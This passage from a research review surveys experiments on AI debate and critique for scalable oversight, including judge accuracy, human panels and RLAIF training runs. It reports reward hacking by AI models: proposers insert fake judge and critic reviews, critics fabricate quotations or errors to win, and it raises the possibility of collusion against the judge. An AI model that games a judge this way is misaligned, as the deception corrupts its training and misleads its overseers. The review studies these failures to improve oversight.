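| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 for the larger Qwen pair, the Gemini pair and the Opus pair. It made no detectable difference for the gpt-oss pair or the smaller Qwen pair, though the samples were too small to rule out gains of 0.03 to 0.05.

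The judges improved mostly at identifying wrong answers. In the three pairings that gained, the F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by only 4 to 7 for right ones. When the larger Qwen pair's judge read the critic's opening along with the answer, instead of the answer alone, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 35 percentage points, and the share of right answers it accepted stayed about the same. Reducing false acceptances matters for training because each one rewards the proposer for bad work, whereas a false rejection only withholds an earned reward.

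Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. On its own, it rejected many correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve, and the critic's opening mainly persuaded it to accept them. After reading the opening, Opus accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct answers, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. A critic that is allowed to agree can therefore also correct an overly strict judge.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict after the full debate as after the critic's opening alone in 94% to 99% of cases. The theory relies on later rounds to narrow the dispute, but this protocol did not require them to, and a critic that named a failing input in its opening had already narrowed it. For labelling answers, one critique is as good as a full debate and takes less compute.

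The gain also did not come simply from giving the judge more text. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants who each produced and defended an answer independently. Compared with one consultant, this changed macro-F1 by a non-significant 2 points for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 6 points for the smaller one. They have not run this check on the puzzles.

### When the critic helps

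Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic improves the judge's verdict only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

The test of the first condition compared the macro-F1 of the critic's own "agree" or "disagree" with that of a judge who saw only the answer. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings where debate helped. It scored slightly lower than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pair. The gains can't be explained simply by models being better at checking answers than at producing them, because this was true of every model, including those in the two pairings where debate had no effect.

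For the second condition, they reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and scored whether it had worked through the problem itself. The judges in the three successful pairings did so at least 88% of the time after consultancy and at least 91% of the time with a critic present. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time after consultancy, but only 31% after a full debate and 16% after the critic's opening alone. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of working through the problem.

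The five pairings can't show that both conditions matter, because the same two pairings fail both conditions and either condition alone would predict the results equally well. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis that fits their data, not an established law.

They did change the judge in one pairing, the larger Qwen pair. They reran the verdicts on its code debates with the 122B model as judge, and also with a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt left out the original's instructions to trace an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, demand a concrete failing input before rejecting, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

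| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

About half of the headline gain for this pairing came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing an answer without a critic, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure. They did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so the gains there may also depend on the prompt. But simplifying the prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge then produced more verdicts that the software could not read.

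The scores in the debate column barely change with the judge or prompt. One explanation is that the judge mostly repeated the critic's opinion. In the three successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) lean towards this view in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post that they rewrote in June, and describe the judge as probably "just rubber stamping". The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is a selection effect, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a judge that checks nearly everything. A judge may work through an example in its response and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

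The June post also added mathematics problems, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of pairing and subject. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, gained 6 points on mathematics, from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate. But its judge scored 0.750 from the bare answer alone, so the critic only offset the misleading effect of the proposer's defence. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, consultancy scored 0.535, the bare answer 0.641 and debate 0.690, so more than two thirds of debate's gain over consultancy disappears when the baseline is the bare answer. The strongest support for debate comes from the puzzles and the larger Qwen pair's code, where it beat the bare answer by at least 15 points.

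### A grader or an adversary?

In the comments on the post, Julian Michael objected that a protocol whose critic may agree with the proposer "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He argued that scalable oversight researchers need to test the adversarial setting. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they said they wanted to train models both in this game and in a zero-sum one.

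Michael is right about what the experiment measures. Unlike Bob in the theory, the critic here has no stake in the verdict, and it helps because it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. If a developer already trusts the critic to do this, its "agree" or "disagree" could serve as the label and the judge would add little. The judge matters when nobody knows whether to trust the critic, a situation this experiment didn't create.

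He also objected that F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly split. Since consultancy makes judges agree more, debate could look better even if both sets of verdicts were random. In his example, half the answers are right, and random verdicts score 0.5 if 50% of them are positive but 0.18 if 90% are. The 0.18 is roughly the F1 for wrong answers alone. Macro-F1 also counts the right answers, which raises the score to about 0.40, so the distortion is smaller than he suggested.

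Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge passed 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, whereas the observed difference was 14 points. They also reported that plain accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for this pair and by about 11 for the Gemini and Opus pairs, all statistically significant. This answers the objection, though the larger Qwen pair's gain is much smaller in accuracy than in macro-F1.

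In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without their arguments, worked as well as either protocol or better. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the rate of false acceptances was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only an answer. These results also depend on the answer key, which is a less obvious problem.

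Elasky and colleagues later traced this to faulty tasks, and an automated review flagged 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates "inclusive" of both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly produced ten values. The judge accepted them, but the test expected nine, so the experiment wrongly recorded a false acceptance. The explanation is plausible and the example convincing, though the researchers were explaining their own disappointing result. Anyone comparing these protocols would do well to check the labels first. Elasky and colleagues dropped BigCodeBench from their main experiments.

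### Judges who already hold a view

The judges in the 2023 experiment began with no strong opinion, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists as a limitation, since people who supervise AI systems will often have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again.

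| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Among mainstream judges, debate scored 15.2 points higher than consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made their judgements worse. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points. Rahman and colleagues report in their main text that this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), though a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

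The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side, and the loss in judges' accuracy came from the sessions in which that side was false. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

Their figures can also be used to estimate how a more reliable consultant would have done. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, judges with a consultant that was right 70% of the time would match the 70.1% accuracy they reached with debate, and a better consultant would take them above it. The rates might not hold, since people may treat an adviser differently if they know its record. The result suggests that debate is safer when the assistant may be unreliable, but it doesn't show that people should prefer a debate to an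 ordinary assistant, because most developers would hope to deploy a model that is right about such claims more than 70% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also recorded judges' beliefs before the debate, and they gave each person only one session so that one debate could not affect how that person judged another. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters or the consultant, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges in each condition began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

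The study involved 507 people across five conditions. When a single judge read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of 9 points between them could be chance.

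In a separate condition, judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for the claim debated. The confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so this encouraging result may not hold up.

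Judgements made with high confidence after the debate were more likely to be right. Of all the individual judgements that followed a debate on the same claim, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. A supervisor could use a threshold like this to decide which cases need further review.

### Model judges and panels

Model judges gained much less. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models without telling them what to believe. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

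Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of these facts already, whereas the human judges did not. This explanation would fit the hidden-passage experiments, since the people in this study would resemble judges who had not read the passage. It doesn't explain why the smallest models lost so much, unless they were too weak to follow the arguments.

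System prompts also gave the models a true or false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when the belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to its false belief may be failing to learn from the debate or just following the first instruction.

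Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges that imitated people. Models given personas with demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, against 69.8% for models without personas and 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues think the difference may come from how strongly the assigned beliefs override what the models know, but nobody has tested this directly.

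Several human judges did somewhat better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of the gain came from the debate, since individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time. Majority voting added about 1 point to that, and confidence weighting added about 3 more.

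Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who deliberated for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Among people who deliberated with two language models, it went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. Voting is also much easier to organise than discussion.

The make-up of a panel of model judges mattered more than its size. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to deliberate to a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five different models, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

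The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may have come from the personas rather than the models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, which is the obvious next experiment because voting worked well for people.

### Speakers that nobody trained to win

The speakers in these recent experiments worked from prompts alone, which could bias the results in either direction. A model prompted to defend a false statement may argue half-heartedly, which would make debate look better at defeating lies than it would be against a determined liar. It would also make consultancy look safer than it is, because a half-hearted consultant misleads fewer judges.

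In the forum discussion of the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, one commenter proposed training the consultant to be convincing, with a slight extra reward for being wrong. If the consultant still ended up honest, this would be evidence that the protocol itself encourages honesty and that the researchers hadn't just been lucky in their choice of model. The commenter also described an easier version, in which the experimenter samples eight arguments for each answer and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. This version assumes that the consultant knows exactly how the judge will react, which current models don't. Elasky and Nakasako tried something similar by choosing the best of four speeches, and found that it helped debate more than it helped consultancy on ARC-AGI puzzles. They say it is speculative to think that training would have the same effect.

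The debates were also free-form, without the rules that the proofs depend on, so their results would neither confirm nor refute the structured protocols in the theory. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

Training is most likely to change the judge's trust in the critic. The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented faults, so a judge that followed them still rejected more bad work than it would have alone. A critic rewarded whenever the judge sided with it could do well by inventing faults that the judge doesn't check.

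## Training runs: what happens when each role has its own reward?

To train a model with a model judge, developers have the model write several answers to the same problem. The judge scores each answer, and an update makes the above-average ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It can be used on tasks that have no answer key, but it reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including wrong answers that the judge marks as right.

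Suppose a model earns 1 point whenever the judge accepts its answer. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right, 38 are wrong in ways the judge usually notices, and 2 are wrong in a style the judge always accepts. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the noticeably wrong ones, so it accepts about 64 answers in all. A right answer earns 0.9 points on average and the persuasive wrong style earns 1, so training favours the persuasive style. If the model ends up giving 40 right answers and 60 persuasive wrong ones, the judge accepts 96. Average reward has then risen from about 0.64 to 0.96, while accuracy has fallen from 60% to 40%.

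Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, recorded this pattern in small models solving school arithmetic problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of a half-billion-parameter model's test answers rose from 62% to 100%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. None of the 12 pairings of model and judge raised accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

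Some of the answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one, the model worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the total.

Wang also trained both models with the answer key as the reward. The larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the judge had been limiting that model's accuracy. The smaller one made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so the judges can't explain its failure to improve, although they can explain its collapse to 2%.

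### What the critic earns points for

A critic might warn the judge about persuasive wrong answers, but its behaviour depends on its own reward. Suppose the judge rejects a right answer 10% of the time when the critic approves it and 30% when the critic objects. For a wrong answer, the rates are 20% and 80%. The table gives the critic's average points under three reward schemes: a point for endorsing the proposer's answer, a point whenever the judge rejects it, or a point for a correct opinion of it.

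| What the critic does | Reward for agreement | Reward for winning | Reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a right answer | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Objects to a right answer | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Approves a wrong answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Objects to a wrong answer | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the critic is rewarded for agreement, it approves every answer. Rewarding it for winning makes it object to every answer, including right ones, but the proposer can still learn from the outcomes because the judge here sides with true objections far more often than false ones. Right answers survive 70% of objections, while wrong answers survive only 20%. This stops working if the critic finds a way of writing that also wins 80% of the time against right answers, because the proposer then gains nothing by being right.

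Rewarding the critic for being right avoids this, but it requires someone who knows which answers are right, and that person could reward the proposer directly. Most research on training debaters has therefore used winning as the reward.

An early attempt to train debaters, described in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then reported the first improvement from such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They kept the hidden passages of the earlier experiments, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, and assigned each debater a side. This design can show that trained debaters inform a judge better, but it can't show whether a model learns to give better answers of its own, because the experimenters chose the answers.

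### Training a proposer and a critic together

Zachary Kenton, who led the 2024 experiments with prompted debaters, has since led a training study at Google DeepMind that lets the model choose its own answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

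They compared three formats, named after the order in which the proposer (A) and critic (B) write.

| Format | What the judge reads | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solution | r | No critic |
| AB | Solution, critique | r | 1 − r |
| ABA | Solution, critique, rebuttal | r, for both the solution and the rebuttal | 1 − r |

Here r is the share of eight separate verdicts that favour the proposer. If six of the eight accept the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles under different prompts, and each role had reasoning that neither the judge nor the other role could see. A role lost points if its critique or rebuttal exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

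To give each role its own training signal, the training procedure picked one turn at random, held the earlier turns fixed, sampled several versions of the chosen turn, and ran each resulting debate to its end. Each critique was therefore compared only with other critiques of the same solution. A fourth group of runs based the reward on the answer key instead of a model judge, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

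Kenton and colleagues used the answer key elsewhere only to measure what was happening. They tracked the proposer's true accuracy and the judge's reliability, which they measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

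The judge that checked the work in the earlier macro-F1 example accepted 60 of 75 right answers and 10 of 25 wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 75% and an MCC of 0.38. If the proposer's writing becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, its accuracy stays at 75% but its MCC halves to 0.19. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, which means winning reward without doing the intended task.

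| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, solution only (A) | 72.6% | Reward kept rising while accuracy and MCC fell |
| Judge, with critic (AB) | 74.7% | Accuracy held near its peak, and MCC stayed stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the solution-only runs and the answer key. Accuracy also held up after the peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. A method that declines after its peak will often leave that developer with a worse model than the table shows.

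The 45% figure is rough because it rests on three solution-only runs, four debate runs with varying word limits and prompts, and a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable, and devoted only half of each batch to improving solutions. The proposer therefore had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge by any given step, which may account for some of the delay in hacking. A solution-only run at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of slower learning from that of the debate format. The transcripts suggest that slower learning doesn't explain all of the delay,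 because the proposers in the two formats ended up writing quite differently.

### What the two roles learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert text written as if it came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such text, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The proposer also wrote with unearned authority, took mathematical shortcuts and claimed that some problems were flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

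In one example, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer counted the 2⁷ = 128 sets of letters from 1 to 7 that could remain on the pile, and put letter 9 on top every time. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704.

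In a solution-only run, which had no critic, the proposer followed its solution with a made-up review in which the critic found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge then accepted 128.

Separate prompts and rewards don't stop a proposer from taking over all three roles by writing the objection and the ruling itself, because the judge receives all the text in one document. The judge must also be able to tell who wrote each part.

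With a real critic present, the late-stage proposer stopped impersonating others, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called problems flawed. The critic could be very useful. In one algebra problem, the proposer needed a value for which a cubic equation had three positive solutions, but it checked only a weaker condition. The critic correctly pointed out, in under 100 words, that the equation had just one real solution at the proposer's value, and the judge rejected the answer.

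At other times the critic quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These objections occasionally won a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

In some runs, the critic's instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. In others, they were to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Both critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. The reward for winning had overridden the honest instruction, as the payoff table would predict.

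Kenton and colleagues also tried instructions that worked against the purpose of the training. They told the proposer to hide an error and give a wrong answer. At first it complied, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its visible solution. With training, it reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with ordinary instructions, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge invented arithmetic errors throughout training, since these continued to earn reward.

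In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because only the proposer's first solution matters after training, and the developer discards everything else, including the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that their critic fell short of this ideal, because it also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.

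The word limit kept this under control. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge unless the designers restrict the players, which considerably qualifies the headline result. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining at length the subtle errors that a weak judge most needs explained.

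### Better answers from a worse judge

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and critic on mathematics under a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and judge hacking got worse.

These two results are compatible because training compares answers to the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques later lower these rates to 40% and 10%. If 80% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. But a right answer still earns 0.3 more on average than a wrong one, so the proposer's incentive to be right is unchanged. The judge's verdicts would therefore still work as a training signal, even though they would be a poor guide if used directly.

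Wells and colleagues used the MATH problem set, which their starting model could already mostly solve, and limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think the limit was needed to leave room for improvement. If so, some of the rise in accuracy might come from the model learning to reason within the limit, which makes the two studies' gains hard to compare.

### How much the judge's ability matters

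Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The solution-only proposer quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched the AB format's accuracy under the normal judge.

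In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, much as prompted rebuttals had added nothing in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. It was useful only when the judge needed more help.

The transcripts behind this improvement are not very reassuring, because under the weakened judge the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and accused the proposer of misreading the question. The proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. One plausible reason is that a rebuttal can expose a made-up quotation that the judge would otherwise have to check itself.

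Removing the judge's reasoning makes it worse in absolute terms and also widens the gap between it and the model it supervises. Wang tested which of these matters more. If the gap matters more, a judge with a larger lead over its model should keep rejecting wrong answers for longer. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over a half-billion-parameter model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the smaller judge took only about 26 training steps to start accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, compared with about 90 steps for the larger judge.

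The judge's skill better predicted how far the hacking eventually went. Wang measured skill by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and the final depth of hacking was −0.69, so hacking tended to go less far with more skilled judges. Size alone was a poor predictor, because judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up accepting between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would once have rejected.

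With so few pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. None of the runs included a critic, and almost all the judges were at least as capable as the models they judged. The results therefore don't contradict the claim that hacking gets worse when the judge is the weaker model, which is the case that matters for oversight. They suggest measuring a judge's skill on the task before relying on its size as a guide.

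### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies scalable oversight, found that a prompted critic may be enough. Its *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitated training by selecting among samples instead of changing weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 per problem. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results as the judge.

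Suppose the judge gives one solution 0.9 and another 0.7 before it reads any critique. The strongest critique of each lowers the scores to 0.2 and 0.6. The first solution is chosen if there is no critic, but the second is chosen if each is scored after its strongest critique. The researchers could vary the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately by changing how many solutions and critiques they selected from.

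The experiments used 28 difficult problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs written in the language Lean. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the drop in accuracy. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate did.

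Choosing a stronger critique helped on some individual problems. In one of these, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random until it has visited every point. The proposer's formula for the average number of moves was N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1.

One critique worked out that case, also got 6, and failed to convince the judge, which gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another got 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The true value is 5: one move to the first tip, one move back, and an average of three more to reach the other tip. The formula does fail on this input, but the winning critique also got the value wrong, and the judge reached the right verdict without catching either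 mistake.

A follow-up comment on the post suggests that extra critiques help mainly by averaging out chance differences between them. Taking the judge's mean score over several ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about training. In their preliminary runs, a critic kept fixed while the proposer trained did no better than no critic at all, so they regard training the two together as essential. The disagreement may come from how strongly each experiment optimized the proposer. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 samples can only find tricks that the model already produces occasionally. Reinforcement learning can discover a trick that works on almost every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and train the proposer to use it everywhere.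 A fixed critic could miss such a trick indefinitely, whereas a critic in training would be rewarded for exposing it.

Kenton and colleagues found some support for this in the solution-only runs. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the judge's reward carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A weakness in the judge stays the same across problems, so a few problems may be enough to teach a model to exploit it.

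They also trained critics with the answer key while keeping the proposer fixed. A critic rewarded for its own correct opinion learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but one rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict improved only slowly. The critic had the knowledge but struggled to convey it to the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or slow to change. Better critics may therefore be of little use without better judges.

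### Separate models or one model in two roles

The DeepMind experiment gave the roles different prompts and rewards but trained them in the same weights. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also separated the weights. It started from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained three "generators" and three "critics", each with its own adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the shared model. Each critic reads the generators' answers and writes its own new answer. Because this is peer debate, there is no judge, and the reward comes from the answer key.

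Their main idea is a formula for the critic's advantage, the number that tells training how strongly to encourage or discourage an output:

A = 2 × (R − G) + L

R is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. G is the share of generators that got the problem right, and L is a small adjustment that favours short answers. Leaving L aside, the formula gives these values:

| Generators that were right | Critic right | Critic wrong | Difference |
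|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

A critic gets the largest reward for solving a problem that every generator got wrong, and nothing for repeating an answer they all gave. Pulici and colleagues say this teaches critics to correct errors instead of copying the majority. The last column gives a reason to doubt this, because being right is worth 2 more than being wrong in every row. Subtracting the same number from the reward for every possible output for a problem leaves the average update unchanged, so a plain reward for correct answers already gives critics the same reason to fix mistakes. The formula can still affect how noisy the updates are and how much each problem counts, because it replaces the usual way of scaling rewards.

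The results fit this reading. The full system scored 41.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies of the same model in the same roles. Critics trained without the special formula scored 41.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the full system (p = 0.095). Pulici and colleagues also report that their critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of problems, more than any other model they tested, but the next best reached 19.3% without such training.

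They found no clear benefit from training several models for the same role either. Using one generator and one critic three times each scored 41.3%, which was not significantly worse than using three of each. They did not test a single set of weights trained for both roles, and they have yet to compare the system with simpler methods, such as voting, that use the same amount of compute.

Sharing weights saves memory, since training with separate weights for each role would need twice as much. Kenton and colleagues warn that sharing weights may make the two roles interfere with each other's learning, but they did not compare the two arrangements. A direct test would be to train the same proposer and critic under the same judge, once with shared weights and once with separate ones.

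Matching the rewards to the theory also does not ensure that training produces the behaviour the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate, in which one player states probabilities for the other's sub-claims. They report that incentives went wrong even though they had carefully aligned the rewards with the theory's assumptions.

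The opposed rewards also work only if both players try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Their approach assumes a starting model that doesn't collude, and relies on training to keep it that way.

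## Error-detection tests: can a critic catch the mistakes of a model like itself?

Most protocols use the same model, or closely related ones, as proposer and critic, so the critic helps only if it can detect mistakes that it might have made itself. Researchers can test this without staging a debate by asking a model to check answers already known to be right or wrong, then counting the wrong answers it accepts and the right ones it rejects.

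In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to write critiques of summaries. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. The study also found signs that the models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques.

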